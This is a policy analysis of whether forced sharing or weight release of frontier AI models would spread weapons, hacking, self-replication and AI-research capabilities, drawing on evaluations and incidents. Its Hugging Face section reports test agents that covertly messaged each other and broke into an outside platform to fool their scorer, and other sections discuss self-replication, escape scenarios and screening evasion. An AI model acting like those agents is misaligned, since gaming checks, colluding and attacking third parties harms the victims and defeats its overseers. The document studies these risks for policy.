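In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The safeguards included measures to stop the model from helping with certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision", prompted by the model's improving test results. One of those tests compared people planning with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the test's uplift ratios as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

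A better plan on paper doesn't prove that anyone could build a weapon. But conclusive proof would require somebody to build one, so a developer has to act on indirect evidence and risk either adding unnecessary safeguards or releasing a dangerous model without enough of them. Anthropic asked whether it could still rule out dangerous help, not whether it had proved that such help existed. Other developers reasoned the same way. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

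Hong and colleagues' trial, which included Opus 4, appeared about nine months after the model's release and found no clear benefit. That doesn't make the precaution a mistake, because a company that waited for such a trial would have offered the model without the extra safeguards for those nine months and then had only an inconclusive result.

Precaution also has a downside, because filters block legitimate scientists too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut a later model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked sensitive work in fields such as virology. An overcautious filter is easy to correct, unlike the release of dangerous weights.

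Closed models aren't always guarded either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback for eleven months, ending in April 2026. About 50,000 people had access.

### Where leading models stand

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the underlying model above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. In June, Anthropic had called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could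 significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The evidence about the second threshold comes largely from small groups of experts. In tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams used the model for up to 16 hours on demanding research scenarios. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken people 15 working days without the model, according to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The equivalent estimate for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new or important.

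Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold but doubts that this kind of test would reveal in advance when a model crosses it. An online assessment of the previous version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion. It objects that the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the chemical and biological findings.

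OpenAI let an outside group, SecureBio, test GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio found no sharp increase in the model's biological abilities, but found a flaw in its safeguards. One test asks a model for help in getting hazardous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. With the separate filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but an early version of Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The new version without filters refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout the testing.

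Some open-weight models also come with safeguards. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company's new model refused or deflected harmful requests 88.9% of the time, on average across types of harm and stages of a conversation. But anyone who holds the weights can remove such refusals. Specialised biological tools are often open as well. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares cite a survey that assessed 57 leading tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

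Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted over the preceding months. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) describes five cases, all involving scientists. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that the cases don't establish a link to any state's weapons programme.

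The cases still matter for diffusion because one group, after Claude refused to help, took its request to another model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic didn't say whether that model answered. A refusal protects the public only if the alternatives are less capable or also refuse, and a diffusion remedy could provide a capable model that doesn't refuse.

### Why biology weighs so heavily in a sharing decision

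A contagious disease spreads by itself, so the attacker's budget doesn't limit the harm. An outbreak might end after a few cases or reach every continent. The rare, enormous outbreaks account for most of the average harm, as they did in Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths.

For the same reason, few attackers are needed. If a remedy gave ten million people an unguarded model and all but one of them used it for homework or medical research, that one person could still cause more harm than the others did good. With a crime like fraud, by contrast, total damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of criminals.

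Wide access also does little for defence in the short run. A programmer who finds a software flaw can often write a repair within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to test and manufacture. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. Clinical trials and manufacturing then took up most of the roughly eleven months before any Western country authorised a fully tested vaccine. AI can help with research, and scientists used protein models during the pandemic to predict how the virus would evade immunity. But giving millions of people access to a better model wouldn't have provided the factories or trial volunteers that were also needed.

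The people who could use a model for biological defence are also fairly easy to identify, since most work for drug companies, universities or public health agencies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted one. This kind of vetting could therefore reach most defenders.

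It would also shut out some legitimate researchers. An expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously thought the September cases could involve ordinary scientists evading geographic blocks to get the help their American and European counterparts already had. If so, a sharing duty that reached foreign universities would have scientific value, but the provider would find it just as hard to tell these scientists from people working on a weapons programme.

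### Screening DNA orders

Some protections work whichever model an attacker uses. The main one is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request and who they are. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. In the risk formula, screening lowers *u*, the uplift per attempt, without taking anything away from the incumbent's competitors.

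Screening of DNA orders is incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium screen voluntarily, and the consortium has for years estimated that they have about 80% of world capacity. Other suppliers have the rest, and laboratories can increasingly make their own DNA on benchtop machines. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework tied screening to government research funding, so it didn't cover privately funded buyers. A May 2025 executive order then required officials to revise or replace the framework. In September 2026, Gounder still listed DNA screening among the gaps.

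A supplier that screens every order can still miss dangerous sequences, because conventional systems largely look for similarity to known hazards, and AI can design sequences that work in a similar way but look different. SecureBio scored a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards at 69.8% on its test of evading commercial screening software. An unguarded model could therefore help with the biology and also weaken screening, so screening isn't a fully independent second barrier. Suppliers would need to improve their software before such models spread, and keep improving it afterwards.

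Screening also can't stop an insider who takes a pathogen from their own laboratory. Disease surveillance, stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and spare vaccine factories would reduce the damage from an outbreak, whatever its origin. Most of these take years to build, while a law could compel a developer to share a model in a day. A legislature planning forced diffusion could reduce the risk considerably by making DNA screening compulsory first.

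## Hacking, autonomous agents and automated AI research

Unlike biology, hacking has no physical stage at which a supplier could check an order. A model can write a harmful program and, if it has the tools, run it against a computer in another country minutes later. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software) and AI that does AI research also have no such stage. A user needs access to the model, some computing power and a goal, but no laboratory. A diffusion remedy that spreads these abilities therefore also spreads most of what people need to use them.

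### How AISI measures hacking skill

AISI tests hacking in two ways. One is a set of narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what code does. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI paper, uses 70 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. Eighteen are for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years of security experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight for an expert with more than ten. The model gets five attempts at each task.

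A model could do well on all of these and still be unable to carry out an attack from start to finish. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that puzzle-style tests are too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and leave out the monitoring that a real intruder would face. So AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

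In a long attack, a small chance of failure at each step adds up. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time, and couldn't recover from a failure, would finish all 32 steps in only 19% of its runs. At 99% per step, it would finish them in 72%. This is one reason a modest improvement in reliability can look like a sudden jump in hacking ability.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Last Ones imitates a small and weakly defended network, so AISI built harder ranges.

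Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

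AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An alert team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion within those 15 hours. The missing safeguards matter less for a law on weight release, because anyone who holds the weights can remove them. For API access, the result is a worst case that would apply only if users got past the provider's protections.

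Tests by the evaluation company Irregular on real software and hardware also show a large improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy problems, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved any at the highest difficulty level. Both models did better on the hard problems than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a problem is for a model.

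These abilities are also improving faster than evaluators expected. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. That change raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold a year to nearly sixfold. A regulator who ordered sharing based on last year's tests could badly misjudge how much hacking ability the next model would add.

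### Why the order of access matters

Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw, so the same model helps both. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

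This differs from biology, where a better model can't supply vaccine factories. But a repair protects only those who install it, and publishing one can alert attackers to the flaw in systems that nobody has updated yet.

Suppose a software company needs one month to find and repair a flaw using a new AI model, and a hospital needs three more months to test and install the update. If attackers get the model on the same day as the company, the hospital could be exposed for up to four months. If they get it five months after the company, the hospital will have installed the update a month earlier. Everyone ends up with the same model in both cases, and only the order of access differs.

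Closed models currently provide some of this head start, since open-weight models trailed them by four to seven months on AISI's tests in July 2026. Requiring developers to publish a model's weights on the day they release it would remove that lead.

However, the value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more for the time being, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He thought autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough for organisations to rely on. One practical reason for the imbalance is that an attacker may not care if their agent crashes the victim's server, whereas a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

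Some protections don't depend on having the best model. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Like DNA screening, these measures would lower the risk of misuse without denying anything to the incumbent's rivals. But they require action by millions of organisations, whereas a screening law would only have to bind the companies that make DNA.

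### Attacks so far

On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected what its spokesman called an "AI-generated" campaign against its systems. Politico reported that investigators had traced it to ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking platform, though the Commission did not name the tool. The attack disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other personnel services for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). Investigators had found no sign of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

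Part of the disruption came from the response to the attack. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) quotes the spokesman's statement that the Commission took down several applications as a precaution and had restored most of them by mid-November.

The case fits a wider pattern. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers typically combine a hacking framework with a cheap open model or with access from an illegal reseller. Security teams originally used such frameworks to test their own defences. ARTEX is currently the most prominent framework, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

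Three weeks earlier, officials had said that they had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly found flaws. The two statements are consistent because the attacks in the later report did not depend on new flaws. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of this activity. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also made them noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

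This exposes a gap in the formula for added harm, *N* × *p* × *u* × *D* × *T*. The formula counts how much AI raises each attempt's chance of success, so a tool that only let attackers make more attempts would appear to add nothing. Suppose a criminal group attacks 100 organisations a year and gets into 2% of them. If AI lets it attack 1,000 with the same success rate, it gets into 20 instead of two. The error hardly matters for bioterrorism because it is so rare, but for hacking the number of attempts may be what changes most.

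The attacks also suggest how much risk sharing a frontier model would add. Criminals can already use cheap models against organisations that neglect basic security, so another such model would add little risk. A model that can get through Zero Energy, which follows many recommended defensive practices, would also endanger careful organisations. The most damaging skills to share are therefore those that freely available tools still lack.

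### Agents that could copy themselves

An operator can normally stop a hacking program by switching it off, but that might not work with an agent that had spread to other computers. Evaluators call it self-replication when an AI system copies itself to new machines and runs there without human help. Resource acquisition means getting the money or computing power the copies need to keep running. Greenblatt sets the threshold at "autonomous replication and adaptation", which also requires the system to cope with changing circumstances.

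AISI tests simplified versions of these tasks, and the models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A real escape would require several such tasks in a row. A system with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. But the 2025 figure probably understates what current models can do, given how much better they have become at long attacks on simulated networks.

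AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. This is less reassuring for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can instruct it to replicate, whereas providers of closed models have no reason to do so.

Open weights would also remove an obstacle to self-replication, because a model and its copies could download the weights instead of first having to get them out of the developer's systems. Large models still need expensive hardware, which would limit how many copies could run and how long they could avoid notice. A self-replicating agent would have to keep paying for machines, stealing them or persuading someone to provide them.

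*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more worrying version, in which escaped agents keep improving themselves and become extremely dangerous only months or years later. An early assessment of the escaped model would then be a poor guide to the eventual harm. The scenario is speculative and requires agents that are good at both AI research and keeping themselves running.

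### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well they could hack. Nobody had stolen or leaked them, and no criminal was directing them.

Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents, without payment from the company. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone and exploit one particular flaw in a practice program, but this was impossible in an estimated 30 to 40% of the exercises.

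Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, where they accessed private databases and code. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The attack wasn't necessary for that purpose. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. The investigators believe that OpenAI used no such check and that the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting their answers.

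About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters switched off for the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and was a small part of the attack, but real networks are often less secure than AISI's hardest range. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

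OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had gained control of an internal software store on 26 June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The attack followed within days. Most of the agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

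The investigators did not assess how much damage the agents did to Hugging Face's security or how good OpenAI's safeguards were. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They found no case of the model lying to them but couldn't rule this out. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

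Keeping a model closed doesn't remove this hazard. The agents did their damage before any outsider had access to the main model involved, so a law forbidding all sharing would not have prevented any of it.

Closed development did make the incident easier to investigate. OpenAI could give the investigators about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including their written reasoning. If the same agents had run on published weights in a private data centre, outsiders might never have seen such records.

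Sharing could also increase the number of places where such an accident can happen. The formula for misuse covers only people who intend harm, so accidents need a separate estimate, which depends on how many organisations run powerful agents and how careful each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has an independent 5% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 19% with four organisations and 40% with ten. In this example, a competition remedy that raised the number of frontier developers from four to ten would roughly double the risk, unless the newcomers were safer than the incumbents or learned from their mistakes.

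### The ability that rivals need most

Most companies that want to challenge a leading AI developer don't need help with weapons or hacking, so a rival making office software or a medical assistant would lose little if its licensed model refused such requests. AI that does AI research is different, because a developer that kept it in-house could make its lead permanent even while sharing every finished product. Korinek and Vipra's proposal to share the leaders' most intelligent tools addresses this problem.

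Tools that automate AI research would also help everyone else build dangerous systems sooner. If the leader shares them, several developers may build models that can design weapons or escape control before anyone knows how to make such models safe. If it keeps them, rivals lose the ability to challenge its lead where that matters most. Vetting users doesn't resolve this conflict. A provider can try to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist, but here even a legitimate rival would speed up the race.

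Spreading AI research ability also weakens other precautions. A developer might remove knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model before sharing it. But if the model were good enough at AI research, a recipient with enough data and computing power could use it to build another model that has the knowledge. Clymer and colleagues regard leaks as more serious once AI can improve AI, because the leaked system can become more capable after the leak.

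Clymer and colleagues define a level of capability at which such spread would be especially dangerous. AI agents reach it if, within about a year and with help from only a handful of people with general technical skills, they could improve themselves or other systems enough to be able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The definition allows the agents up to nearly 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. No amateur has anything close to that, so agents that meet the definition might be dangerous only in the hands of large companies and states. Clymer and colleagues are very uncertain that such rapid improvement will happen.

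They also acknowledge that spreading AI could strengthen defences, distribute the benefits and reduce the concentration of power. But they judge that at this level of capability, caution should prevail until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to share AI. It would also preserve the leader's advantage until they provided that proof, which could take long enough for the advantage to become permanent.

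### Testing Greenblatt's threshold

Greenblatt expected to turn against open weights once models could replicate by themselves or speed up AI research enough to make algorithmic progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast. Algorithmic progress is AI improvement from better methods rather than more chips.

If better methods set the pace of progress, a speed-up of 1.5 times would let a developer build a dangerous model in two years instead of three. The speed-up would also apply to every later capability, so its effect on *T* would be much broader than that of releasing one model with one dangerous capability.

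The threshold may also be close. By Anthropic's figure, AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. If that share took no time and the people it freed could take over an equal part of the rest, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. AI would need to do one-third of the work to reach 1.5. The true speed-up could be lower, because experiments also have to wait for computing power, or higher, because AI also helps people with the rest of the work. Nobody outside the company can easily check its figure, and a developer that wanted to avoid a sharing duty would have a reason to report a high number.

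It is less clear that 1.5 is the right threshold for opposing open release. Greenblatt tolerated open release below it partly because of the benefits to outside safety research, and a model that speeds up AI research might speed up safety research too. Open release could then become more valuable as it becomes more dangerous. But a company trying to catch up would probably use most of the extra research capacity to improve its products. The argument for sharing is stronger when the recipients are safety researchers, but they would not challenge the incumbent.

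Much also depends on what the leader does with its lead. A developer six months ahead could stop for up to six months to test a worrying system without losing first place. If it had to share its research tools and the lead shrank to one month, a six-month pause would put it five months behind. Clymer and colleagues similarly argue that slower spread gives time to establish safety practices before more developers reach the frontier and coordination becomes harder. But a developer could equally use its lead to go faster, and then no rival would be close enough to offer customers or governments an alternative.

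A compromise would be to share research tools after a delay. At today's pace of progress, a rival that received a six-month-old tool would stay close behind the leader. At ten times that pace, the same tool would be as outdated as a five-year-old tool is now. A fixed delay would therefore stop preserving competition just when automated research began to matter most. The regulator could keep shortening the delay, but each reduction would give society less time to prepare.

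Withholding the tools would also fail if somebody stole them. Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to protect such software from very well-resourced attackers, and expect that to take years of work beyond what the leading companies do now. Cheap and capable hacking models would make this protection harder. A law that exempted research tools from sharing but required developers to publish their best hacking models could spread both.

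## Mandatory release of model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share copies. AISI points out that honest users then send no data back to the developer, pay only for computing power to run the model, and know that no one else can later change or retire their copy. These advantages make weight release attractive to the leader's rivals, but attackers get the same freedom and privacy.

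### What the developer loses for good

A company that hosts its own model can watch how customers use it, ban accounts, strengthen safeguards when someone finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. It loses all these powers when it publishes the weights.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the previous version. People download OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, more than three million times a month. The company can't withdraw it in the same way, because existing copies would keep working even if the model were removed from the download site.

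Mandatory release also deprives governments of a means of control. When the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled them worldwide, which it could not have done if the weights had been public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

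Releasing a model's weights also makes repairs voluntary. A provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once, but a fix to published weights helps only the people who install it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that when many products rely on the same few open models, one unrepaired flaw can cause many of them to fail together. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote that framework.

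### The five tests applied to weights

Published weights clearly pass one of the five tests of contestability, since anyone who has them can modify the model. The other four depend on things the weights don't include.

The licence determines whether a rival can build a competing product. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A law that mandates weight release would have to set the licence terms, or the leader could publish its model and forbid rivals from using it to compete. Such a licence would restrain honest companies, which the leader can sue, but few criminals, so it would remove most of the competitive benefit of release and leave most of the misuse risk.

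A rival needs enough hardware to run the model if it is to set its own price and survive being cut off by the developer. Kimi K3's weights are 2.8 trillion numbers, which even at half a byte each take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot, the model's developer, ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it. A rival without its own data centre would have to rent one, and would then depend on a cloud company instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the cloud company is neither the developer nor its close partner.

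Access to a model's weights only partly enables other developers to train a successor, the ability that matters most for whether a lead becomes permanent. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with much more training. It scored 65.7% on a difficult coding test, just below the 66.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So a developer can get close to the frontier by improving existing weights. But Moonshot also used practice tasks from hundreds of fields and the computing power to train on them, and a release of weights includes neither.

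Published models usually come without their training data or the software that trained them. According to The Decoder, Moonshot also released a technical report and tools for running AI agents at scale, which is more than most developers provide. A developer that published only because the law required it would probably release just the weights. A legislature that wanted rivals to train successors would have to list the documentation, data and software it required.

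The leader would also keep its customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models on feedback from users. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, saw little danger from user data. If Interconnects is right, a leader could release the weights of every model it sells and still keep the feedback that improves the next one.

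### How far open models trail

Requiring developers to publish model weights would add only the capabilities that voluntary releases would not soon have provided. AISI's July 2026 study estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking by matching each open model with the closed models that performed about as well. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse in the simulated attack. In 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

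AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,500 with V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, and actual costs may vary. A large difference in cost matters for hacking because attackers can profit by making more attempts.

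Kimi K3 appeared in the same month, and AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. With credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

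In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. Because the network had no defenders and the assessment was preliminary, the results show only that K3 could take over small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it initial access.

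K3 came much closer to the frontier on general tests than on hacking. The Decoder offers a possible reason. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, K3 would have learned little advanced hacking from them, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is speculation, but if it is right, filters on a hosted model may keep dangerous skills from models trained on its answers as well as from its users, while a duty to publish the weights would hand over those skills directly.

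By the autumn, open models had caught up with the closed models of the spring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was strong at building complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic had announced the first model with this ability, Mythos Preview, five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

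In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the newest Moonshot model with an Anthropic model from June. They performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither completed AISI's hardest one. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed about the same while the hacking ability available to everyone had increased.

### Why the estimates differ

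*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a much shorter lag for the same model. Raschka counted the days between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

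| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release, 177 by 3 December |

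Much of the difference between estimates comes from the ability being measured. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the general lag had averaged four months since January, shorter than its later estimate for hacking. The choice of tests matters too. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions, intentionally or not.

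Even two general indexes can disagree. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one index when it first became available in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the same index, but Raschka's index puts it level with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a release duty that covered private models would bring capabilities forward by more time than the table suggests.

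The general lag better indicates how much rivals would gain from a forced release, while the hacking lag better indicates how much hackers would gain. On the late-2026 figures, rivals would get general abilities about three months early, and hackers would get their tools five to seven months early. This rough comparison suggests that requiring developers to release the whole model would speed up misuse more than competition.

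### What a duty on the leader would add

Forcing the leading developer to publish its model weights would release a stronger model than any now open. In July 2026, the leading closed models could run their own code on the target in about half of the browser tests, while the open model Kimi K3 could do so in none. Publishing one of those closed models would have made that ability available to everyone at once.

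Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Attackers had to wait about five months for an open model of similar skill. Compulsory publication of Mythos Preview's weights would have removed the defenders' head start.

Later evidence shows why the head start was useful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

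How much a duty adds also depends on what a handful of companies choose to release. If Chinese developers had not published their recent models, Amazon's Ergo would have been the best open-weight model in early December, and the general lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. *T*, the time by which the remedy brings a capability forward, would have nearly doubled. A law passed while voluntary release is common could therefore become much more dangerous later, even if its text stayed the same.

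Mandatory release could also become more useful, because rivals need it most when nobody publishes weights voluntarily. Moonshot had a practical reason to publish, since other companies could then serve the customers it lacked the computing power to serve itself. A leading company with plenty of data centres does not have that reason.

If the release requirement applied only to models on sale, the leading developer might keep its best model in-house for research and sell a weaker one. Its rivals would then get only the weaker model's weights, and its lead in automated research would continue to grow. Extending the requirement to internal models would close this loophole, but it would also force the release of systems that nobody had yet prepared for public use.

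### How well safeguards survive

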